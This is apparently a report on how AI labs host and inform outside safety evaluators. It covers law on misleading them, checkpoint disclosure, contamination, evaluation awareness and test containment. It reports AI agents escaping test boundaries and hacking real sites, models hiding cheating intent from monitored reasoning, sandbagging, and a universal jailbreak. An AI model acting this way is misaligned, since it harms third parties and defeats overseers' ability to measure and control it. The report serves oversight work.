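| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No right of access; labs describe their use of outside assessors | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Built on disclosure by the lab, like SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
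| White House Accord | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | A pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | None |

Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act cover general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a lab for the technical documentation the Act requires, and for any other information it needs to assess the lab's compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. A lab's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the lab remains fully responsible for what they send.

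If the documents don't provide enough information, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Before making a formal request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the lab about its internal tests and safeguards. The Act leaves the details of evaluations, including how experts take part, to implementing rules.

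Under Article 101, a lab can be fined if it intentionally or negligently supplies misleading information in response to a request, ignores the request, or fails to give the Commission access to the model. The maximum fine, as a share of turnover, is three times that for obstructing a competition inspection. But the duties are narrower than in competition law. Articles 91 and 92 do not let officials enter a lab's offices, seal a room or question an engineer on the spot, and they contain no separate offence of destroying records before a request arrives. The Act does require labs to keep their technical documentation up to date, and the EU representative of a lab based elsewhere must hold a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. But this documentation would not include most of the internal messages and raw logs that an evaluator might want.

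These articles also protect only the Commission and the experts it appoints, not evaluators hired by the lab. The role of hired evaluators in the European system comes from the Code of Practice, which labs can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise independent external evaluations of models that pose systemic risks. They may skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Signatories promise these evaluators only "appropriate" access, the term that Charnock and colleagues tried to make concrete with their access levels.

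A lab that deceives its own evaluator could later be fined for misleading the Commission. Suppose the lab gives the evaluator a weakened model and she reports that it is harmless. If the Commission then requests the lab's safety documentation under Article 91 and the lab sends her report without explaining what she tested, the lab has given the Commission misleading information. If the Commission never asks, deceiving the evaluator may have no legal consequence under Article 101(1)(b), the clause on misleading answers, although it could still breach the lab's duty to evaluate its model properly.

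### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on disclosure. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks and uses third parties to assess them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must report how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally. The law does not require it to hire an evaluator or to give one any particular access. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

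SB 53 has no offence of obstructing an evaluator either. Its closest provision bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its own framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Since the ban does not specify an audience, it arguably covers what a manager tells an evaluator in a private meeting as well as what the lab publishes. But it covers only statements, so it would not apply to a lab that silently deletes a log or switches on a temporary monitor, unless a court accepts that the lab's conduct or its other answers created a false impression. The SEC's rule avoids this problem because it forbids any action to mislead the auditor.

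SB 53 is more helpful on redaction. A lab may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule is close to the disclosure test, but it covers only the documents that SB 53 requires, not redactions that a lab negotiates in an evaluator's own report.

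The duty to report incidents was also narrow. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting. SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", a term that centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents were being evaluated when they escaped, and nobody was physically hurt. The terms of the outside investigation were therefore largely set by agreement between OpenAI and the three researchers it admitted. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The researchers knew about these limits but had no legal right to better terms.

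New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days for most critical incidents in California. The state attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements. As in California, the penalties concern what the developer tells the state and the public, and the law gives private evaluators no general right of access to its records or staff.

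Two other California bills focused on auditors and certifiers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and offered developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. That defence would make certification more valuable and so increase the temptation to mislead the certifier. AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their conduct and a way for the public to report misconduct. Such rules can keep dishonest auditors out of the market, but a lab may still deceive an honest one.

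### Federal law and the White House Accord

No US federal law gives outside evaluators access to AI labs. Goyal and colleagues note that some bills in Congress would require audits of frontier AI companies. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a proposal, so it gives labs no legal duties to evaluators.

General criminal law applies when a lab deals with the federal government. Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, a person who knowingly and wilfully lies about a material fact in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years. This probably covers false answers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, even though labs work with it voluntarily. Section 1519 sets a prison term of up to 20 years for destroying, altering or falsifying a record with intent to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper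 administration of a federal matter. It can apply before an investigation has begun if the person acted in anticipation of one.

Silence is harder to punish than lying. Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device", but a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) that this requires a legal duty to disclose the fact. David Safavian, a government official, had asked an ethics officer for advice about a golf trip with a lobbyist and had left out relevant facts. The court found that neither asking for advice nor agreeing to answer an investigator's questions had obliged him to volunteer everything he knew. A lab that voluntarily lets federal testers in is in a similar position. It must not lie to them, but staying silent about a problem may not be a crime unless a law, regulation or agreement requires the lab to disclose it.

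For the hypothetical lab whose script deletes logs the day before a visit, liability under section 1519 could depend on who employs the evaluator. If she were a federal investigator and an employee let the script run to obstruct her investigation, he could be prosecuted under that section. If she worked for a nonprofit and no government body was involved or expected to be, the section would probably not apply, even though she would lose the same evidence.

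The White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates no legally binding duty to cooperate. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a "joint commitment" and "statement of principles" under which the companies voluntarily accept "robust internal controls". An evaluator who is obstructed cannot sue under the Accord, and a company can leave it without paying a fine. It has still had some practical effect. ITPro reported that OpenAI cited it when announcing its contracts with four evaluators, and those contracts may be legally binding.

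A voluntary promise can also gain legal force if a company advertises it and then breaks it. Consumer protection law generally forbids businesses from deceiving their customers about anything. In November 2026, California tried to use this principle against OpenAI.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his office served the company with a subpoena on 29 September as the inquiry widened to other incidents. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

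In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state claims that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation by refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

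OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face one (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). He also said in a statement that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to share information with the state (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when these articles appeared.

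The suit makes two legal claims, neither of them for obstruction. The first rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second on public nuisance, which concerns harm to a whole community. The state seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation it proves. It uses the alleged stonewalling mainly to argue that a court should intervene, saying it can't otherwise learn how many violations there were or how much danger remains.

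By the four tests, the complaint contains two accusations. If OpenAI told investigators that there had been more than 80 incidents and declined to describe most of them, it refused openly, and the investigators could ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while it failed to follow its own policies and went ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If OpenAI knew this when it gave the assurances, it was concealing a material fact. Concealment is harder to prove than open refusal, because the state must show what the company said, what was true at the time and, for concealment in this report's sense, what the company knew.

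The case may produce more information than the investigation did. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote the paper on audit access, told Myrow that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could yield a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account private. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the break-in. A company that has received such a demand will find it much harder to explain a routine deletion as an oversight.

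## Presenting the right model for testing

An evaluator's result describes the model she tested under particular conditions, but her readers usually want to know about the model that customers use or the one that the lab's own engineers are running. The tested model represents the model in use if no difference between them would materially change the answer to the evaluator's question. For example, a friendlier tone won't affect a test of whether a model can find flaws in software, but it could change the result of a test of how much the model flatters people.

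A model's name doesn't always identify a single version. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna but kept the July versions in two of its products, Codex and Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* distinguishes the versions by month of release. An evaluator who published a result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" that autumn without giving the release month would have left readers unsure which version she meant.

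### Early and final checkpoints

Evaluators often receive a checkpoint saved before training ends. Apollo Research reports in *A Science of Scheming* that it tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.4 and a representative final checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo found that the Opus 4 snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Because the snapshot was early, Anthropic could act on the finding before release, but the finding was also weaker evidence about the model that customers received.

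An early checkpoint can also make a model look less capable than it will be. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview before deployment and later received a newer checkpoint. That checkpoint did better at hacking tasks and was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models attack.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests of several snapshots from different points in training, including some without safeguards. Some snapshots did better on biological and chemical weapons questions, and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic based its final assessment of dangerous capabilities on the highest scores that any snapshot achieved. This prevents it from missing a danger because it tested a weak snapshot, although the combined scores may not describe any single model.

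A lab that can offer only an early checkpoint should tell the evaluator what training remains and let her repeat some of her tests on the final version. The lab should also make clear who is vouching that the tested checkpoint matches the released model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a checkpoint that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". This wording is suitably careful because relying on such a statement does not confirm it, and proving a model's identity takes separate technical methods.

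### What to fix and disclose

The checkpoint is only one of the things that can alter a result. Before testing starts, a lab should settle the following with the evaluator in writing:

| Item | What the lab should specify |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | An exact identifier, its date, and any training still to come |
| System prompt | The standing instructions the model receives in ordinary use, and any changes for the test |
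| Safeguards | Which filters, monitors and refusal training are active, and at what settings |
| Tools | What the model can use during the test, such as a web browser, and what customers' copies can use |
| Test software | The version and settings of the harness, including how it handles long tasks |
| Computing budget | The reasoning setting and the limits on text, attempts, time and cost |
| Visibility of reasoning | Whether the evaluator sees the raw chain of thought, a summary or nothing |
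| Later changes | Who will tell the evaluator if any of these change, and how quickly |

The software used to run a model in a test, called a harness, matters most on long tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant information as a task grows longer. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model. OpenAI therefore asks outside capability testers to run at least a baseline through Codex, the software its users are likely to have, and METR (2026) received a guide to setting it up for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is legitimate preparation, but evaluators should also be free to use their own harness, because supplying the harness gives the lab control over one more part of the test.

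The computing budget can have just as large an effect. When AISI raised the budget in a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI's playbook recommends describing such a score as performance under a particular budget, not as the limit of what the model can do. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model succeeds at a harmful task once in 20 attempts and each attempt costs $10, a success costs about $200, which many attackers could afford.

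Testing a model at a realistic setting can still leave out some of the ways people use it. OpenAI ran all its safety evaluations of the August models at their lowest reasoning settings, because these account for the vast majority of use. The results may therefore be less informative about how the models behave when a user turns the reasoning up. OpenAI disclosed the choice, so an evaluator could decide whether to test the higher settings.

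Seeing a model's reasoning can change how an evaluator interprets its answers, even though the answers stay the same. This happened in Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI has shared its models' reasoning with METR and Apollo since GPT-5.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model has enough knowledge to help someone make a dangerous virus. If a filter blocks her questions, her test measures the filter rather than the model's knowledge. That knowledge would still matter if a user got round the filter, a thief copied the model's weights, or an employee used an unfiltered copy. To measure it, she needs a version of the model that will answer her. In its playbook, OpenAI accordingly treats refusals as a possible source of error in capability tests and asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals spoiled.

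That version would not show whether the safeguards work. To test them, she needs a version with all the filters, monitors and refusal training that customers' copies have, at the same settings. She also needs to attack the safeguards as a capable adversary would. OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible attack within a defined budget, because simple prompts can make safeguards look stronger than they are, while an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger.

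An evaluator comparing two models needs to keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both, even if neither model then performs at its best. OpenAI does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment (a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend), because too little is known about how the harness affects such tests.

A safeguard result is hard to interpret unless readers know which safeguards were active during the test. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts in a biology test and answered 99 per cent of the safe ones correctly. The best models refuse more than 90 per cent of the high-risk prompts by combining safeguards inside the model with others around it. To judge how well the released product is protected, readers therefore need to know whether both kinds were active during SecureBio's test.

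Late changes can leave the final safeguards untested. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration issue stopped AISI from verifying the final version. The Decoder says the issue was in the deployed version. A lab can reduce this risk by leaving time for a retest before release.

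Ideally, the evaluator receives the model both with and without its guardrails. OpenAI, for example, gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual guardrails. The lab should explain how it made the unguarded version, because training a model not to refuse may also weaken its other abilities. A low score could then understate what the original model can do.

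### The Llama 4 leaderboard episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. Meta's announcement cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The score put Maverick in second place, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the version people could download. Users noticed that the experimental version's answers were unusually long and full of emojis.

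LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers, and it changed its rules. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its Llama 4 models on test questions.

Meta knew that the two versions differed, and the gap between second and 32nd place shows that the difference was material. It is less clear whether Meta had disclosed this. Its announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena, which ran the test, considered the explanation inadequate. Building a model that people enjoy talking to was legitimate, and Meta could have avoided the dispute by entering both versions under clearly different names.

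Voters on LMArena judged which answers they preferred, not whether the model was safe. But a lab could mislead a safety evaluator in the same way, by giving her a version tuned to be more cautious than the one it sells. If she tested only that version, customers could learn little from her results about the model they use, even if the results were accurate.

### Training on the test and training away the signs

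A model trained on an evaluator's questions may have memorized the answers. This is called contamination, and it often happens by accident because labs train models on huge amounts of internet text, where copies of many tests circulate. OpenAI's playbook advises evaluators to use private or newly written tasks and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. A lab can help by searching its training data for the tests and reporting what it finds. It should also promise not to train on questions the evaluator sends.

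A model can also find answers during a test if it can browse the web. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered one of Opus 4.6's web-research scores from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent after a better detection method flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still solved eight. Although the correction was small, Anthropic recorded it in the system card, where an evaluator could see the error and its size.

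Training can also remove the evidence of a problem without removing the problem. Suppose a lab finds that its model sometimes claims to have finished work it has not done. The lab trains the model until it stops making such claims in the lab's tests. The model may have become more honest, or it may only have learned which claims the tests catch. The lab can't tell which from the tests that guided the training, because the model would pass them either way.

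OpenAI researchers produced this effect in an experiment reported in 2025. They penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and often continued to cheat. In a study published in July 2026, Apollo found that the reinforcement learning that labs use in production made models more inclined to seek whatever they believed their grader would reward. Visible misbehaviour has been falling in leading models, but some of this apparent improvement may therefore come from models getting better at pleasing graders.

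Labs have good reason to train models out of bad behaviour, so an evaluator cannot treat all such training as suspicious. She needs to know which behaviours the lab trained against, which tests it used, and whether the training rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discusses such pressure on the chain of thought, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. A lab can also keep a checkpoint from before the training for comparison and set aside some tests that never guide training.

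Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 claims little significant risk from contamination or Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. An outside evaluator could check this claim if she had the training history and the reserved tests. METR has proposed that outside reviewers analyse a lab's internal incidents and ask whether its training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment.

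### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can spoil a result as thoroughly as a specially tuned version can, even when the lab has been completely open.

Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, then released the model on 5 February. In a summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo reported finding no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing but said that the model very often remarked on being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It therefore declined to give a formal assessment and said that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic published this statement, which made clear that Apollo's involvement was not approval.

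AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 to look for attempts to sabotage AI safety research, and found none. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 11.4 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5, but it was better than both at recognising evaluations. When AISI asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 72 per cent for Opus 4.5. When shown a single evaluation, it recognised it 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5.

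Apollo and AISI may have differed so much in how often they saw the model remark on being tested because they used different tests, and possibly different snapshots of the model. An evaluator can't measure a model's awareness of being tested simply by counting these remarks. AISI warned that the model might behave differently when it had a real opportunity for sabotage.

Evaluation awareness isn't limited to Anthropic's models. Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had observed. Apollo had also found that a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sandbagged, which shows that evaluation awareness can be harmful.

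A lab cannot yet promise an evaluator a model that will not recognise her tests, but it can give her more information and time to design them. Anthropic repeated some of its own tests on Opus 4.6 while inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated, which an outsider could do only with white-box access. Anthropic also looked for sandbagging by having another model grade the transcripts, asking a researcher to review the suspicious ones, and investigating large drops in scores between earlier and later checkpoints. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that it found no explicit sandbagging but could easily have missed a subtle form that the model did not put into words. A lab should share findings like these before the evaluator designs her tests, and give her earlier access to the model so that she has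 time to make the tests more realistic.

### How access affects what an auditor can detect

Goyal and colleagues tested what an auditor needs to detect different problems. They varied access to the model's internals, the amount of data (the number of queries or transcripts) and computing power. A small neural network, called a probe, stood in for the auditor. They measured computing power by the probe's number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it.

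| | Fairness | Substituted responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access | Prediction; raw score; three hidden layers | Prediction; raw score; three hidden layers | Reply text; word probabilities; hidden layers at six depths |
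| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Most useful resource | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

A classifier sorts inputs into categories. In these experiments, it answers yes or no. Its raw score measures the strength of that answer, and its hidden layers are the intermediate stages of its calculation.

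In the fairness task, the probe estimated the difference between the average predictions for two groups. If a classifier predicts yes for 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.15. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Greater access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's answers, so an auditor who collects enough of them gains little from inspecting the model's internals.

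In the second task, the researchers simulated a dishonest developer. The auditor sends an input x, but the developer secretly runs the model on another input, x′, and reports that response instead. To make the fraud hard to spot, the researchers chose an x′ that produced the opposite answer with similar confidence and otherwise resembled x as closely as possible.

The measure of detection was AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. On average, adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. Full access therefore brought the average to about 0.69, which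 made detection possible but far from reliable. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little, and larger probes rarely helped.

Access mattered because a bare "yes" is a plausible response to almost any input. An auditor could tell that it was the wrong response to x only if they already knew how the model behaves. The first hidden layer works directly on the input and probably preserves information about it that later layers lose. If the developer ran the model on x′ instead of x, the activity in that layer may not match what x would produce.

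The result also depends on how cleverly the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute only for its closeness to x, without matching its confidence, the raw score was enough for near-perfect detection. Their simulated developer also always handed over the genuine internal activity for x′, which a more determined developer might fabricate. They argue that faking many layers consistently is harder than flipping an answer, but that detecting such a fake would require a sophisticated probe and many samples.

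In the third task, the language models had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe had to identify the lies without seeing that instruction. The hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More data made up for part of the missing access. AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

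Those high scores applied only to the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With all the data and access, AUROC averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on new kinds. In one new setting, where models under pressure chose a different answer from their usual one, the probes for two models did no better than guessing. More data, and sometimes more access, worsened performance on new kinds of lies, perhaps because the probe had overfitted to its training examples. The amount of access needed also varied between models. Full access improved detection by 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone.

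The experiments on substituted responses provide less direct evidence about advanced AI. Each classifier took five numbers as input, gave a yes-or-no answer, and had fewer than 900 parameters, and the data were artificial. A language model has billions of parameters and can word the same answer in many ways, which might make a substitution easier or harder to notice. The probe also learned from about 1,050 other classifiers for which the researchers knew which responses were fake, and an evaluator visiting a lab has no such collection.

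The simulated developer also ran the right model on the wrong input, whereas a lab that supplies a specially tuned version replaces the model rather than the input. The experiments did not test whether an auditor could detect a replaced model. They do show that, for some kinds of deception, an auditor who cannot inspect a model's internals cannot make up for this by asking it more questions.

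## Hosting evaluators on the lab's premises and computers

To inspect a lab's source code, its monitoring systems or the internal activity of its models, an evaluator usually has to work inside the lab. The lab provides her desk, laptop and login, and has good reason to restrict how she uses them. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, AI companies worry that evaluators on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. But restrictions that protect trade secrets can also prevent evaluators from finding faults.

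### Preparing the site

The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, studied the security risks of giving outsiders access to frontier AI in a project that Google supported. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts and lists seven risks: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. The paper rates these risks for six kinds of access, from sending the model queries to working with its internals, training data and computing infrastructure. Its principles include giving people only the access their task requires, setting an end date for it, and planning as if an attacker had already got in.

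The ratings can help a lab choose its security controls. The lab then has to work out what each control might cause the evaluator to miss:

| Control | Risk it reduces | Finding it could prevent | How to keep the finding possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate work room | Visitors see or overhear unrelated confidential work | Staff routinely ignore certain alerts | Let her spend time beside the team that handles them |
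| Lab-issued laptop | Files leave on the evaluator's own machine | A fault that only her own software would reveal | Check and install her tools before she arrives |
| Accounts that expire | A forgotten login still works after the visit | A repair that did not last | Agree how she can regain access for a follow-up |
| Limited access to code and data | Theft of, or damage to, unrelated systems | An agent that runs outside the monitored systems | List everything that exists, including what she cannot open |
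| Cap on computing | Runaway costs or misuse of the account | Misbehaviour that occurs once in thousands of runs | Name someone who can raise the cap the same day |
| Approved analysis tools only | Confidential records reach an outside AI service | A pattern spread across millions of messages | Run several AI models for her on the lab's own servers |
| Escorts | Visitors wander into unrelated areas | A problem that employees will mention only in private | Use escorts from another team, who wait outside meetings |
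| Logs of her activity | Theft goes unnoticed | A fault that the lab explains away once it sees her searches | Keep the logs from the team under review |
| Checks on notes leaving the site | Trade secrets leave in a notebook | A mismatch between what she saw and the lab's later account | Keep a sealed copy that neither side can alter |

A lab should test these arrangements before the visit, because a broken login can use up a day of the evaluator's time there. A week beforehand, an employee from another team could sign in with the evaluator's permissions, open every promised file and run a small test. This preparation is legitimate because it makes the evidence easier to reach without changing it.

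Code permissions need particular care because an evaluator can't ask for a repository (a store of code) she doesn't know exists. Suppose she is checking whether a monitor covers everything the lab's AI agents do. If some agents run from a repository that is closed to her, she may wrongly conclude that the monitor covers them all. A list of repositories with a one-line description of each would let her ask about the gap, or at least report it, without seeing the code.

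Evaluators with a small computing budget may never see rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 2,000, they have a 22 per cent chance of seeing this at least once in 500 runs and a 95 per cent chance in 6,000. Before setting the budget, the lab should ask them how rare a failure they hope to detect.

Evaluators need analysis tools because internal records can be far too long to read. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An evaluator needs a way to trace each machine-written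 summary back to the original records, and enough days to check a sample by hand. She should also have a choice of AI tools, because otherwise she might have to rely on the lab's own models to sift evidence about those same models.

The evaluator's searches can reveal what she suspects. If the team under review sees her looking for signs that a monitor failed on a particular night, it can prepare an explanation before she asks for one. The lab still needs a record of her activity in case someone steals data, but it can have security staff outside that team keep the logs. It can allow them to read her notes and queries only after an alert, and require them to tell her when they do.

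### Containing the tests

An evaluation can itself cause harm. To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators may turn off its safeguards and give it targets to attack, so a mistake in the setup can expose real computers to its attacks. OpenAI (2026) described two such cases on 4 August.

One incident occurred at AISI, which was testing models on cyber ranges. AISI had disabled the filters that normally block hacking requests and had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would. The instructions named the simulated networks the models could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the intended boundary. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services and tried to make a server in the test environment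 reachable from the internet. The others involved another lab's models.

AISI started the evaluation on 25 July. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August.

The other case involved Irregular, a cybersecurity testing firm, which had intended to run its tests offline. It told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error connected them. The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and paused the evaluations.

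Outside evaluators had set up both test environments. Hosting such a test would make the lab responsible for containing it, but it would not guarantee containment, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's own testing. After the two incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access, reduced safeguards, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping rules and notice of incidents. For a hosted hacking test, the lab and the evaluator could settle these points as follows:

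- Block outside connections in the network as well as forbidding them in the model's instructions, and check from inside the test that the block works.
- Give fictional targets names that nobody can register on the public internet.
- Supply passwords and keys that work only inside the test.
- Appoint someone to watch network traffic who can stop the test at any hour.
- Agree on what will trigger a stop and how quickly each side must report an incident to the other.

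Tighter containment can also make a result less informative. AISI had good reason to allow internet access, since an isolated model may appear less capable than one that can fetch its own tools. The lab could put copies of common tools inside the test, but the evaluator would then learn little about how well the model finds tools for itself. A lab could also misuse a stopping rule by halting a test that was going badly and citing safety. Agreeing on triggers in advance makes this harder, especially if the evaluator can report every stop and its reason.

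### The evaluator's own security

Evaluators attract attackers because they may hold keys to unreleased models and to versions without safeguards. On 31 August, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year and said it believed the attackers had not accessed sensitive information in either.

METR sorts company data into four categories. The first two are published material and unpublished work that involves only public models. The third includes results from private models, hidden chains of thought, and keys to unreleased or unguarded models. The fourth is business information such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents. METR keeps the third and fourth categories behind information barriers, which allow access only to particular staff.

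In March a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a key to public models. A flaw in the researcher's application disabled its login check, and attackers stole the key. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits that a model developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely produce heavy use and strange errors, and the key had no spending limit. The information barrier worked, however, because this researcher had no access to sensitive data or keys.

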